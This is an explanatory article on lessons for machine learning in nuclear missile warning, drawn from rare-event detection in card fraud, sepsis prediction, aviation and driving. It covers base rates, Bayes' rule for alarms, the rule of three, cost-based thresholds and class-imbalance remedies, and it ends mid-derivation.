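# Lessons for nuclear attack detection from rare-event machine learning in fraud, medicine, aviation and autonomous driving

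## Rare events and the two detection problems in missile warning

Rare-event detection in statistics and machine learning means finding a few important cases among many unimportant ones, such as a stolen-card purchase among ordinary purchases, a tumour among healthy mammograms, or two aircraft on converging paths. Missile warning is a problem of this kind. Satellites and radars monitor for launches around the clock, almost everything they detect is harmless, and officers have minutes to identify the exception. Several countries' armed forces want machine learning to help with this task, and engineers in payment fraud, medical screening, aviation and automated driving have already spent years on similar problems.

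How much of these fields' experience applies to missile warning depends on what the system has to detect. Thousands of rockets have flown within view of warning sensors in tests, space launches and wars, but no country has ever attacked another with a nuclear missile.

### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Engineers build one from labelled examples, which are past cases described by measurements (features) and marked with the right answer. For a track in a missile warning system, the features might include speed, altitude and motion, and the label records whether a missile made the track. A positive is a case in which the event sought, such as a fraud, a cancer or a launch, is present, and a negative is one in which it is absent.

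A simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score p between 0 and 1. Training begins with arbitrary weights. The program scores each example and computes a penalty, which is −log p if the example is labeled positive and −log(1 − p) if it is labeled negative. The penalty is large for a confident wrong answer and close to zero for a confident right one. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty, and repeats the cycle over the whole data set until the penalty stops falling. Deep neural networks stack many layers of such sums, but they usually learn by the same cycle.

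Rarity already causes trouble during training. If one case in a thousand is positive, only one term in a thousand comes from a positive, and the weights mostly reflect the negatives. If there are no positives, every term is −log(1 − p), so training can bring the total close to zero, its lowest possible value, by pushing every score towards zero. The resulting program will never raise an alarm.

The system raises an alarm when a case's score exceeds a threshold that somebody has chosen. A lower threshold catches more real events but also produces more false alarms. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about one in five tracks with a score of 0.2 turns out to be a missile. A classifier can rank cases in the right order and still be poorly calibrated, which can mislead a commander who reads the score as a probability.

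### Counting hits and misses

Suppose 100,000 cases contain 100 positives. The base rate, the share of cases that are positive, is 0.1%. A detector might produce the following counts.

| | Event present | Event absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 99,580 | 99,600 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of real events that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real events, here 80 of 400, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that the system flags, here 320 of 99,900, or about 0.3%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right, here 99,660 of 100,000, or 99.66%.

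An unplugged detector misses all 100 events, but it correctly leaves all 99,900 negatives unflagged, so its accuracy is 99.9%, higher than the working detector's. For a rare event, an accuracy figure quoted alone is therefore worthless, and a vendor who offers one should have to supply the four counts behind it.

### Two questions for one set of sensors

Satellites with infrared sensors first detect the heat of a rising rocket's plume and send the data to command centres in near-real time, while ground-based radars detect and track the object itself (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*). Software at the command centres searches the data for markers such as a strong thermal signature or a ballistic trajectory. In the United States, an alert requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems. The alert then goes to centres such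 as the National Military Command Center, where senior officials review the data and check it against further sources before deciding what to do. The software keeps changing, and Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, expects FORGE, its new ground system for infrared satellite data, to support the round-the-clock warning mission by early 2027.

Missile warning involves two decisions: whether a sensor track is a real missile (launch detection) and whether what the sensors show is a nuclear attack (attack detection). Real launches are rare among the tracks, but the sensors do record them, and operators can usually establish afterwards what flew. The archive for launch detection therefore gains labelled positives over time, while the archive for attack detection contains only negatives.

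*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction: AI may be good at detecting launches, but it may not understand the political and military context well enough to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat.

Once a missile's engines burn out, its path follows largely from physics, so a computer can estimate the point of impact without having learned from examples. This narrows the problem of attack detection, but it still leaves open what the missile carries, whether anyone meant to fire it, whether an enemy is feeding the sensors false signals, and whether a handful of tracks is the start of a war or a fault in a satellite. A Soviet duty officer faced that last question in 1983.

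### How rare is rare?

The standard data set for research on card fraud comes from Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015) and covers two days of purchases by European cardholders in September 2013. It contains 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions. The best public figure for missile tracks comes from a Space Force press article, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). It reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A machine-learning filter for false tracks was meant to improve that ratio. If both numbers describe the same stream, there are only five or six real events a month. That looks low for a period with wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and the article does not define a "real event", so the ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

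The other figures in the table are rounded. US screening registries record about five breast cancers per 1,000 mammograms. US federal statistics for 2023 show roughly 38,000 fatal road crashes over about 3.2 trillion vehicle miles. Mid-air collisions between airliners are too rare for a count to be very informative, so the table instead gives a planning limit, the International Civil Aviation Organization's ceiling for fatal accidents from lost vertical separation in the upper airspace where airliners cruise.

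| Event | Positives | Out of | Base rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer found at screening | about 5 | 1,000 mammograms | 0.5% | US screening registries |
| Card fraud | 492 | 284,807 transactions | 0.17% | Dal Pozzolo and colleagues |
| Real missile track | 1 | about 1,200 potential events | 0.08% | Sodders |
| Fatal road crash | about 1.2 | 100 million vehicle miles | a rate per mile, not a share of cases | US federal statistics, 2023 |
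| Mid-air collision | at most 5 fatal accidents | 1 billion flight hours | a planning limit, not a count | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Nuclear missile attack | 0 | nearly 70 years with intercontinental missiles in service | unknown | historical record |

The top three rows are shares of cases and are directly comparable. Real missiles are about half as common among potential missile events as frauds are in the card data. Launch detection therefore shares a difficulty with fraud detection, though a bank collects more positives in two days than the Space Force's figures imply for several years. The rates for roads and aircraft depend on the unit (a crash per mile is rarer than a crash per journey), so they cannot be ranked with the top three.

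The last row differs in kind from the others. The United States attacked two cities with nuclear weapons in 1945, but propeller-driven aircraft dropped those bombs, as Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* notes, and the attacks left no sensor data that resembles a missile attack.

### What a clean record proves

A zero in a table still carries some information, and a short derivation shows how much. Suppose a system has come through n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

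(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after 100 trials without a failure is about 3% (more precisely, 2.95%). Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

A launch detector that has missed none of 1,000 real launches has a miss rate of at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At five or six real launches a month, collecting that many would take about 15 years, unless the detector's makers test it on archived tracks. There have been no real attacks on which to test attack detection, so the same calculation cannot narrow its miss rate, which could be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

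The rule also gives an upper bound on the base rate of nuclear attack. Nearly seventy years have passed without one since the first intercontinental missiles were deployed in 1959, which is compatible with a risk of up to 4% or 5% a year. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same each year and independent of other years, which is implausible given the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

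When the rule fails, it is usually because that assumption is false. A thousand peacetime test launches from the same few ranges are not independent trials of how a detector would perform in a war, with hundreds of missiles rising at once and an enemy jamming the radars. The bound holds only for conditions like those of the trials, however many years of peacetime data are added.

### Scharre, Mineiro and the missing data

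Much of the public argument about AI in nuclear warning is about this gap. On 24 January 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a debate on whether the United States should rely more on AI in its nuclear command, control and communications, the network that carries warnings to the president and orders to the forces. In the transcript, CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), the two debaters disagree strongly at the start but only a little by the end.

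Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staff member, argued for the motion. An intercontinental missile leaves roughly 25 to 30 minutes for a response. Every minute that machines save in processing data, characterising objects and working out flight paths gives the person who has to decide another minute. She would use AI almost everywhere in the system, but not to release weapons automatically.

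Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, replied that there is no training data set for nuclear war: "Thankfully, we don't have one." He said a system is effectively blind outside the range of its training data, and a nuclear crisis is outside that range by definition. By contrast, he said, developers of self-driving cars collect plentiful data on the same roads where the cars will operate, yet the cars have still run into concrete barriers, parked vehicles and a fire truck. The cars also improved partly by having accidents, and nuclear forces cannot learn that way. He worried most about a system that performs well for years of peace, earns its operators' trust and then fails in the one situation that matters.

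Mineiro acknowledged the lack of data but did not think it weakened her case, because she wanted to use AI for pattern recognition, classification and flight paths and leave judgement to people. In his closing remarks, Scharre said that using computer vision to identify a mobile missile launcher was sensible, but that having a predictive system warn of a surprise attack was a terrible idea. Much of their disagreement disappears once the two detection problems are separated, because Mineiro was mostly defending the use of AI for launch detection, for which data exist, while Scharre was mostly objecting to its use for attack detection, which has no such data.

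Scharre doubted that faster output from an algorithm would help leaders who do not know whether to believe it, since the prediction might only add noise to an already chaotic half hour. Mineiro did not estimate how many minutes AI would save, so it is hard to weigh that benefit against the added noise. Her argument is also weaker than it looks, because the launches on file do not include a mass attack, and a detector that handles single test flights well may struggle with several hundred missiles at once.

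Scharre's argument also has a weakness, because people have no experience of nuclear attack either, and nobody concludes that they should be removed from the warning centre. His answer was that people can use context and adapt to novelty, while AI cannot. As a general claim about AI, this has become outdated since January 2025, because general-purpose models can now handle many problems that were not in their training data. His argument about testing is stronger. Even if a model could recognise a nuclear attack by reasoning from general knowledge, no one could measure how often it would succeed.

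Scharre had helped to work out the argument five years earlier in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), which considered software that would warn of a preemptive strike before any missile is launched. The paper said there is "zero actual data" on what reliable signs of such a strike would be. Handwritten rules would not solve this problem, because the analysts who write them do not know the signs either. Machine learning could at best detect unusual activity. In a crisis such activity is ambiguous, because a country preparing to strike first may look the same as one that fears a first strike and is preparing to fire back.

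Their historical example is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that tracked the balance of forces with the United States and was supposed to show the leadership when a preemptive strike had become necessary. Intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched what their leaders already believed. Its output then deepened the leaders' fears, and there was never a real attack that could be used to correct it.

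Horowitz and colleagues thought automation could help with warning by reducing false alarms, scanning more data for unusual activity than analysts can, and giving people more time. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites their paper among works that see AI as potentially stabilising. One of the paper's suggestions fits the distinction between launch and attack. The Soviet system of 1983 displayed the words "launch" and "missile strike" when its satellites had measured a flash of light. A screen that reported the flash would have left the inference to the officer, but it would also have added a step to his work.

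### What the Pentagon wanted in 2026

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI should inform but never make such decisions. But the government published no new review in 2025, which makes it harder to tell whether the posture is changing (Saalman, 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*).

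Within that limit, the US military wants AI for many purposes, some of them unrelated to warning. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reports that in August 2026 the Air Force was looking for a single AI interface to the maintenance data of its ageing Minuteman III missiles. The request relevant to detection came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Its solicitation *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with a deadline of 24 September 2026, describes software that would merge video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software should separate closely spaced objects, attribute events to particular actors and predict threat behaviour. It should display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within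 two.

The project description does not mention nuclear attack. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) places the project in the context of missile defence, where crews short of interceptors must decide quickly which targets to engage. But most American nuclear command systems also serve conventional missions, as Saltini and colleagues point out, and a tool that sorts missile tracks for one purpose could easily end up being used for the other. DIU wants alerts that can feed both "automated workflows" and human analysts.

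Each alert is to carry a confidence score. For launch detection, a buyer can test the scores by replaying archived tracks and counting how many of those scored 0.9 really came from missiles. The same replay gives recall and the false-alarm rate. For attack detection, it gives only the false-alarm rate, because the archive contains no nuclear attacks from which to calculate recall or check a score of 0.9, however the software produced it. DIU counts the ability to generate or use synthetic data and simulation in a vendor's favour. Simulated launches would supplement a real archive, and engineers could check them against it. Simulated nuclear attacks would be the only positive examples available, so a classifier trained on them would learn its designers' assumptions about how such an attack would look.

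## How base rates and costs decide what an alarm means

An officer who sees an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be real. That probability depends on how often the event occurs, as well as on recall and the false-alarm rate. Hospitals encountered this with a program that predicts sepsis, and the same arithmetic applies to missile tracks.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

Suppose a system examines N cases with base rate b. Of these, bN are positives, and a system with recall r flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are negatives, and with a false-alarm rate f the system flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision. N cancels, which leaves

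precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. It converts a prior, the probability of the event before the alarm, into a posterior, the probability after it. With odds in place of probabilities, the rule becomes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × (r / f)

Statisticians call r/f the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the system is to flag a positive than a negative. The detector that caught 80 of the 100 events among 100,000 cases has a likelihood ratio of about 250, which is very good. But the odds of an event were 1 to 999 before the alarm, so the alarm raised them to only about 1 to 4.

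Precision is 50% when the false-alarm rate f equals rb/(1 − b), where r is recall and b is the base rate. For a rare event, an alarm is as likely to be right as wrong only when the false-alarm rate is about as small as the base rate. With one real missile among roughly 1,200 potential events, that rate is about 0.08%. Raising recall from 80% to 100% multiplies the odds that an alarm is right by only 1.25. Engineers can sometimes cut false alarms by a factor of ten or a hundred, which improves precision almost in proportion.

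### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a vendor of hospital record software, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which (6.6%) involved sepsis.

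At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, nearly one in five. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, a precision of 12%. Recall was 33% and the false-alarm rate was 17%, which gives a likelihood ratio just under 2, so an alert nearly doubled the odds that a patient had sepsis.

Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* puts the number at 15, even with a single alert per patient. The counts of flagged and septic patients fit Singh's figure. Both figures may overstate the model's usefulness, because doctors had already begun treating many of the septic patients it flagged. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received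 timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospital stays flagged.

Epic disputed the study. Its own tests had given an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.63 at Michigan. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Singh attributed the gap to differences in how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict what clinicians had already recognised. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, similar to Michigan's, with very large differences between hospitals.

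AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing models but a poor guide to how likely an alarm is to be correct. Version 2 of the Epic model, released in 2022, shows how much a model's AUROC and the reliability of its alarms can differ. It uses decision trees that hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

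Three studies tested version 2 in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and set each system's threshold to give 60% recall. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) ran the model at Mass General Brigham, in the Boston area, without showing its scores to clinicians. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) did the same at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area, with a version that nobody had retrained locally. The table compares their results with the Michigan test of version 1.

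| Health system | Version | Base rate | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 6.6% | 33% | 17% | 12% |
| University of Michigan, 2024–25 | 2 | 4.1% | 60% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 2 | 6.4% | 60% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 2 | 3.5% | 60% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2 | 1.8% | 60% | 4% | 20% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2 | 2.9% | 82% | 19% | 11% |
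| Tufts Medicine | 2 | 3.3% | 62% | 12% | 14.5% |

Version 2 is clearly better. When Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at the same recall, the original had a precision of 7% to 14% and version 2 had 13% to 26%. Its AUROC reached an excellent 0.92 at MetroHealth, but four in five of the patients it flagged there did not have sepsis.

We can check Bayes' rule against the Mass General Brigham row. True alarms are recall times the base rate, 0.824 × 0.029 = 0.024, and false alarms are the false positive rate times the share of negatives, 0.193 × 0.971 = 0.187. Precision should therefore be 0.024/0.211, or about 11.3%, and Dutta and colleagues measured 11.4%. They never got precision above 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached.

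MetroHealth has the lowest base rate in the table but higher precision than Michigan, because its false-alarm rate is about a quarter as high. The threshold that gave 60% recall also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get very different recall and false-alarm rates, and there is little reason to expect a missile-warning threshold to transfer any better between satellites with different sensors.

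Some of the recall figures are also generous. In a patient's first hour, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as misses lowers recall there from 60% to about 42%. A buyer of missile-warning software would want to ask whether its recall figures exclude tracks too short or too faint to score.

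### What counts as one case

The table counts each hospital visit once, but the model scores patients every 15 minutes and can raise many alerts about the same person. Tuttle and colleagues compared the two ways of counting. Precision was 14.5% per patient, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they counted each prediction separately, and treated it as correct only if sepsis followed within eight hours, precision fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

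Part of the difference comes from hindsight. The per-patient analysis takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began and ignores any earlier false alerts for the same patient. A nurse on the ward doesn't know whether or when sepsis will begin, and has to deal with every alert as it comes.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, AUROC fell further, to 0.53. This is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, and the mute then blocks the correct alert that follows.

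Satellites report continuously too, so a false-alarm rate for missile warning means little without its unit. If an infrared sensor takes one frame a second, a rate of one false alarm in a million frames produces one every eleven or twelve days. Operators need to know how many alarms to expect per shift, and commanders need to know how many will reach them in a year.

### The Space Force's filter for false tracks

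The Space Force has tried to improve precision in launch detection with a project called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. The project won Space Systems Command's first "Fight Tonight" contest, which drew more than 80 entries from the command's own staff, according to Kane's *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*. The prize covered $3 million of the project's $5.4 million budget, Sodders reports. Anita McCorvey, who led the winning team, was responsible for maintaining the existing warning satellites and their ground systems.

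The team expected both real and false tracks to multiply as the Space Force added satellites. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which developed the software, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors make the problem worse because they also pick up more things that are not missiles.

The filter compares dozens of features of each track with logs of past operations and classifies the track as real or false while it is still in progress. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the filter removed 80% of the false tracks and discarded no real event.

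If about five of 6,500 potential events each month are real, removing 80% of the false tracks leaves about 1,300, or some 43 a day, down from more than 200. Precision, the share of tracks that are real, rises from roughly 0.08% to 0.4%. The filter has a recall of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. Its false-alarm rate is close to that of the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, but its precision is far lower because real missiles are much rarer among tracks than sepsis is among patients. The filter saves a lot of work, but people or other software still have to find the real missiles among the remaining tracks.

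The finding that no real event was lost is harder to assess, because the Space Force has not published how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the study had the same mix as daily operations, the number would be about 83. By the rule of three, losing none of 83 real events is compatible with a loss rate of up to 3.6%, or about two real launches a year. These figures are calculated from the published ratio and are not Space Force estimates. Developers often add extra positives to a test set, which would lower the 3.6% limit. Neither Kane nor Sodders states whether the developers kept the test tracks out of training.

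If the filter wrongly rejects a real launch, the harm depends on what it does with rejected tracks. Public accounts differ on this. McCorvey's team wanted to reduce how many false events operators see. Stengel described software that would still show the operator a doubtful track, with a note that it does not look like a real missile. Showing doubtful tracks is safer but saves less work, because someone still has to look at every track.

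It is unclear whether the filter ever entered service. Sodders gave a target of January to March 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also expected operational use in 2025, on data from the geosynchronous satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). The Space Force does not appear to have announced that the filter is in use. In September 2025 its warning squadron in Colorado accepted new processing software for FORGE, the ground system that now handles SBIRS data. Space Operations Command announced improvements in speed, accuracy and cyber defence but did not mention the filter, which may have been absorbed into FORGE, delayed or dropped. The 80% reduction in false missile tracks is therefore a study result, and there is no published record of how the filter performs in operation.

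### Costs and the threshold

The right threshold for an alarm depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Raising an alarm then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

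(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose a bank loses $5 in staff time and goodwill when it blocks a good payment, and $100 when it lets a fraud through. It should block any payment whose probability of fraud is above 5/105, or about 4.8%. That includes a payment that is 95% likely to be honest, because blocking 20 good payments costs the bank the same $100 as missing one fraud.

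The formula requires real probabilities, which many systems do not produce. At Mass General Brigham, a sepsis score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, so applying a 4.8% threshold directly to such scores would give an arbitrary result. Training on artificially balanced data also distorts probabilities. Engineers have to calibrate the scores first, which requires recorded cases of the event they want to detect.

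The rule can also be used to work out how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify an existing threshold. At the sepsis threshold with 11.4% precision, Mass General Brigham would have had nearly eight false alarms for each true one. Acting on those alerts beats ignoring them only if missing a case does at least eight times as much harm as a false alarm. Dutta and colleagues made this comparison more fully using decision curve analysis, which calculates a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds. The model was worth using only at low thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm. That condition is probably met if a nurse takes a second look at each patient the model flags, but it might not be if every flagged patient gets a course of strong antibiotics.

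In launch detection, a false track takes up perhaps a minute of an operator's time, while a missed missile could destroy a city or an army base, so the threshold for showing a track to a person should be very low. Even 240 false tracks for each real one may be acceptable if there are enough operators. The Space Force can estimate the cost of their time and test its thresholds on archived launches.

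### Why nuclear attack has no agreed threshold

For an attack alarm, a false alarm and a miss may both be catastrophic. The formula gives a threshold of 99% if a false alarm is 100 times as bad as a miss, 50% if they are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 100 times as bad. Neither data nor better software can narrow this range, because the disagreement is about how to value outcomes that nobody has experienced.

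The harm from an error also depends on what leaders do after the alarm. A false alarm could start a nuclear war if the president launches, but causes a frightening half hour if the president waits for more information. A missed attack is worst for a country that relies on firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. A country with submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate after a missed attack. The engineer who sets the threshold would have to predict these decisions, and leaders might decide differently if they knew how low the threshold was.

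The assumption that correct decisions have no cost also fails, because a correct warning of a nuclear attack is still followed by the attack. Without that assumption, C_FN becomes the difference between the cost of an attack without warning and the cost of one with warning. If early warning would save bombers and leaders but few cities, that difference may be much smaller than the total damage. C_FP is not reduced in this way, because nothing happens if the alarm is false and nobody acts on it. This favours a high threshold for retaliation, though people who think that prompt retaliation is what deters attacks would value the warning more.

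A more workable approach is to give each response its own threshold. Waking a senior officer does almost no harm, so a one-in-a-thousand probability of attack may justify it. Sending bombers into the air is riskier because an adversary may see them and respond. The threshold for an irreversible step such as launching missiles would have to be far higher, and no existing record can show that a system's scores are accurate enough to apply it.

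### The meaning of an attack alarm

Bayes' rule can still show how convincing an attack alarm ought to be under stated assumptions. Suppose a warning system would detect a real attack 99% of the time and has a 10% chance each year of producing a false alarm serious enough to reach national leaders. If the probability of attack is 0.1% a year, the posterior is

0.99 × 0.001 / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.999) ≈ 1%

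With an attack probability of 1% a year, it is about 9%. All three inputs are assumptions, and the table shows how the answer changes with two of them.

| Yearly probability of attack | False alarm: 10% a year | False alarm: 1% a year | False alarm: 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% | 98% |

The yearly risk in the bottom row is about the highest that is consistent with nearly seventy years without an attack. Even at that risk, an alarm from a system that produces one false alarm a decade is more likely to be false than true.

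Recall hardly affects what an alarm means. If the system would detect only half of all attacks, the figure in the top left cell falls from 1% to 0.5%. This is fortunate, because nobody can measure recall for attacks, but recall matters a great deal to anyone who takes the absence of an alarm as reassurance. The false-alarm rate has a much larger effect on what an alarm means, and it is measurable up to a point. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 10% a year takes about 30 years without a false alarm. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years, during which the system would have to stay the same.

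### Crisis intelligence and the prior

Yearly averages hide how much the risk of attack varies from day to day. A 1% yearly risk spread evenly is about one chance in 36,500 on any given day. Suppose the risk rises to 1% on a single day during a severe crisis, while the false-alarm rate stays at 10% a year, or about one in 3,650 a day. The probability that an alarm that day is real would then be 97%, compared with 9% for the same alarm on an average day.

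This is a legitimate use of context, and it is why an attack alarm on a quiet day deserves suspicion. But false alarms also become more likely in a crisis. Armies test missiles and disperse launchers, air forces fly more, someone may be jamming the radars, and tired officers assume the worst about ambiguous signals. If false alarms become 100 times as frequent, the probability that an alarm on the dangerous day is real drops from 97% to 27%. Nobody knows how much more frequent they would become, and any probability between 27% and 97% is plausible.

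Intelligence about an adversary's preparations should multiply the prior odds of attack by its own likelihood ratio, which is how much more often such preparations occur before an attack than in a crisis that ends peacefully. Suppose spies report that an adversary has sent its submarines to sea. If that happens three times as often before attacks as in peaceful crises, the report triples the odds. If adversaries who only fear being attacked do it just as often, the report should leave the odds unchanged. Dutta and colleagues could check their sepsis model against 5,832 real cases, but there is no case of attack from which to estimate how often such preparations come first. Analysts have to use their judgement instead, and that can go wrong, as it did in VRYAN, a Soviet program that used reports chosen to suit its leaders' fears.

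Merging intelligence with sensor data can also lead officers to count the same evidence twice. Suppose an intelligence report justifies a tenfold increase in the odds of attack, and the software has already included it in a confidence score. An officer who has read the same report and trusts a high score more because of it counts the report twice, so odds that should have risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 rise to 1 in 10. A system that combines radar tracks with classified reports, such as the one the Pentagon sought in 2026, should therefore show a score based on the sensors alone next to its combined score.

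### When a second sensor helps

If two sensors make their errors independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose two such warning systems each have a 10% yearly chance of a false alarm, and an alarm counts only if both report an attack within half an hour of each other. Their false alarms will coincide about once in a million years. If each system detects 99% of attacks, the pair still detects 98%. When the probability of an attack is 0.1% a year, a double alarm has about a 99.9% chance of being real, compared with 1% for a single alarm.

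Suppose that one in a hundred of the first system's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, such as a fault in shared software or a training exercise loaded into the wrong computer. Double false alarms then occur about once in a thousand years, and the posterior probability of an attack falls to 50%. This dependence would be hard to find in testing, yet it removes most of the benefit of the second system. A warning centre assessing a new sensor therefore needs to know which faults could affect both it and the existing sensors.

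Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could flag a patient partly because a doctor already suspected an infection. To the doctor, the alert looked like an independent second opinion. When Kamran and colleagues, whose results Dutta and colleagues summarise, tested only predictions made before treatment began, the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

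American missile warning uses several kinds of hardware. Mission Delta 4, the unit responsible for it, operated three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground-based radar in September 2025, according to Space Operations Command. Radar detects reflected radio waves, so sunlight on a cloud that causes a false detection by an infrared satellite should not affect it. Two infrared satellites are less independent of each other, particularly when the same ground software processes their data. One ground system, FORGE, already handled both SBIRS and the older Defense Support Program satellites, according to Space Systems Command, and it is to take in several new constellations. The last two Defense Support Program satellites left service in September 2026 (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*), so one separately designed generation of hardware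 is gone. Adding satellites to one ground system would improve coverage but would not necessarily give more protection against a software fault.

Requiring two sensors to agree also misses more launches and delays the warning. If each sensor detects 80% of launches and their errors are independent, both will detect only 64%. A radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so waiting for confirmation uses up part of the half hour in which leaders would have to decide.

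For launch detection, that tradeoff is usually worth making, and engineers can measure it by checking how often both sensors detected the same archived launch and how often both gave the wrong result together. For attack detection, a second sensor protects only against alarms when nothing was launched. Satellite and radar would both correctly detect a research rocket on an unexpected course, but their agreement would not help determine whether it carried a warhead or who had meant to fire it.

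## Reweighting, resampling and synthetic examples

A classifier trained on a thousand negatives for every positive learns mostly about negatives. Engineers have worked on this problem, known as class imbalance, for more than twenty years. They can give each positive more weight, discard negatives, copy positives, create synthetic positives, or keep the training unchanged and lower the alarm threshold.

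The standard card-fraud dataset contains 492 frauds and 284,315 legitimate purchases. The table shows what each remedy would require to give the two classes equal influence.

| Remedy | What the engineer does | On the card-fraud data |
|---|---|---|
| Class weights | multiplies the penalty for each positive | each fraud counts 578 times |
| Undersampling | discards negatives at random | 492 honest purchases remain |
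| Duplication | copies the positives | about 578 copies of each fraud |
| SMOTE | creates artificial positives between real ones | 283,823 artificial frauds |
| Moved threshold | trains on the original data and lowers the threshold | alarm at a score of 0.17% instead of 50% |

A short calculation shows how closely these remedies are related. Take a group of cases that look identical to the classifier, and let p be the share of them that are positive. The classifier gives them all the same score s. With a class weight of w, the average penalty is

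−wp × log s − (1 − p) × log(1 − s)

The penalty is lowest when its derivative is zero, which happens at

s / (1 − s) = w × p / (1 − p)

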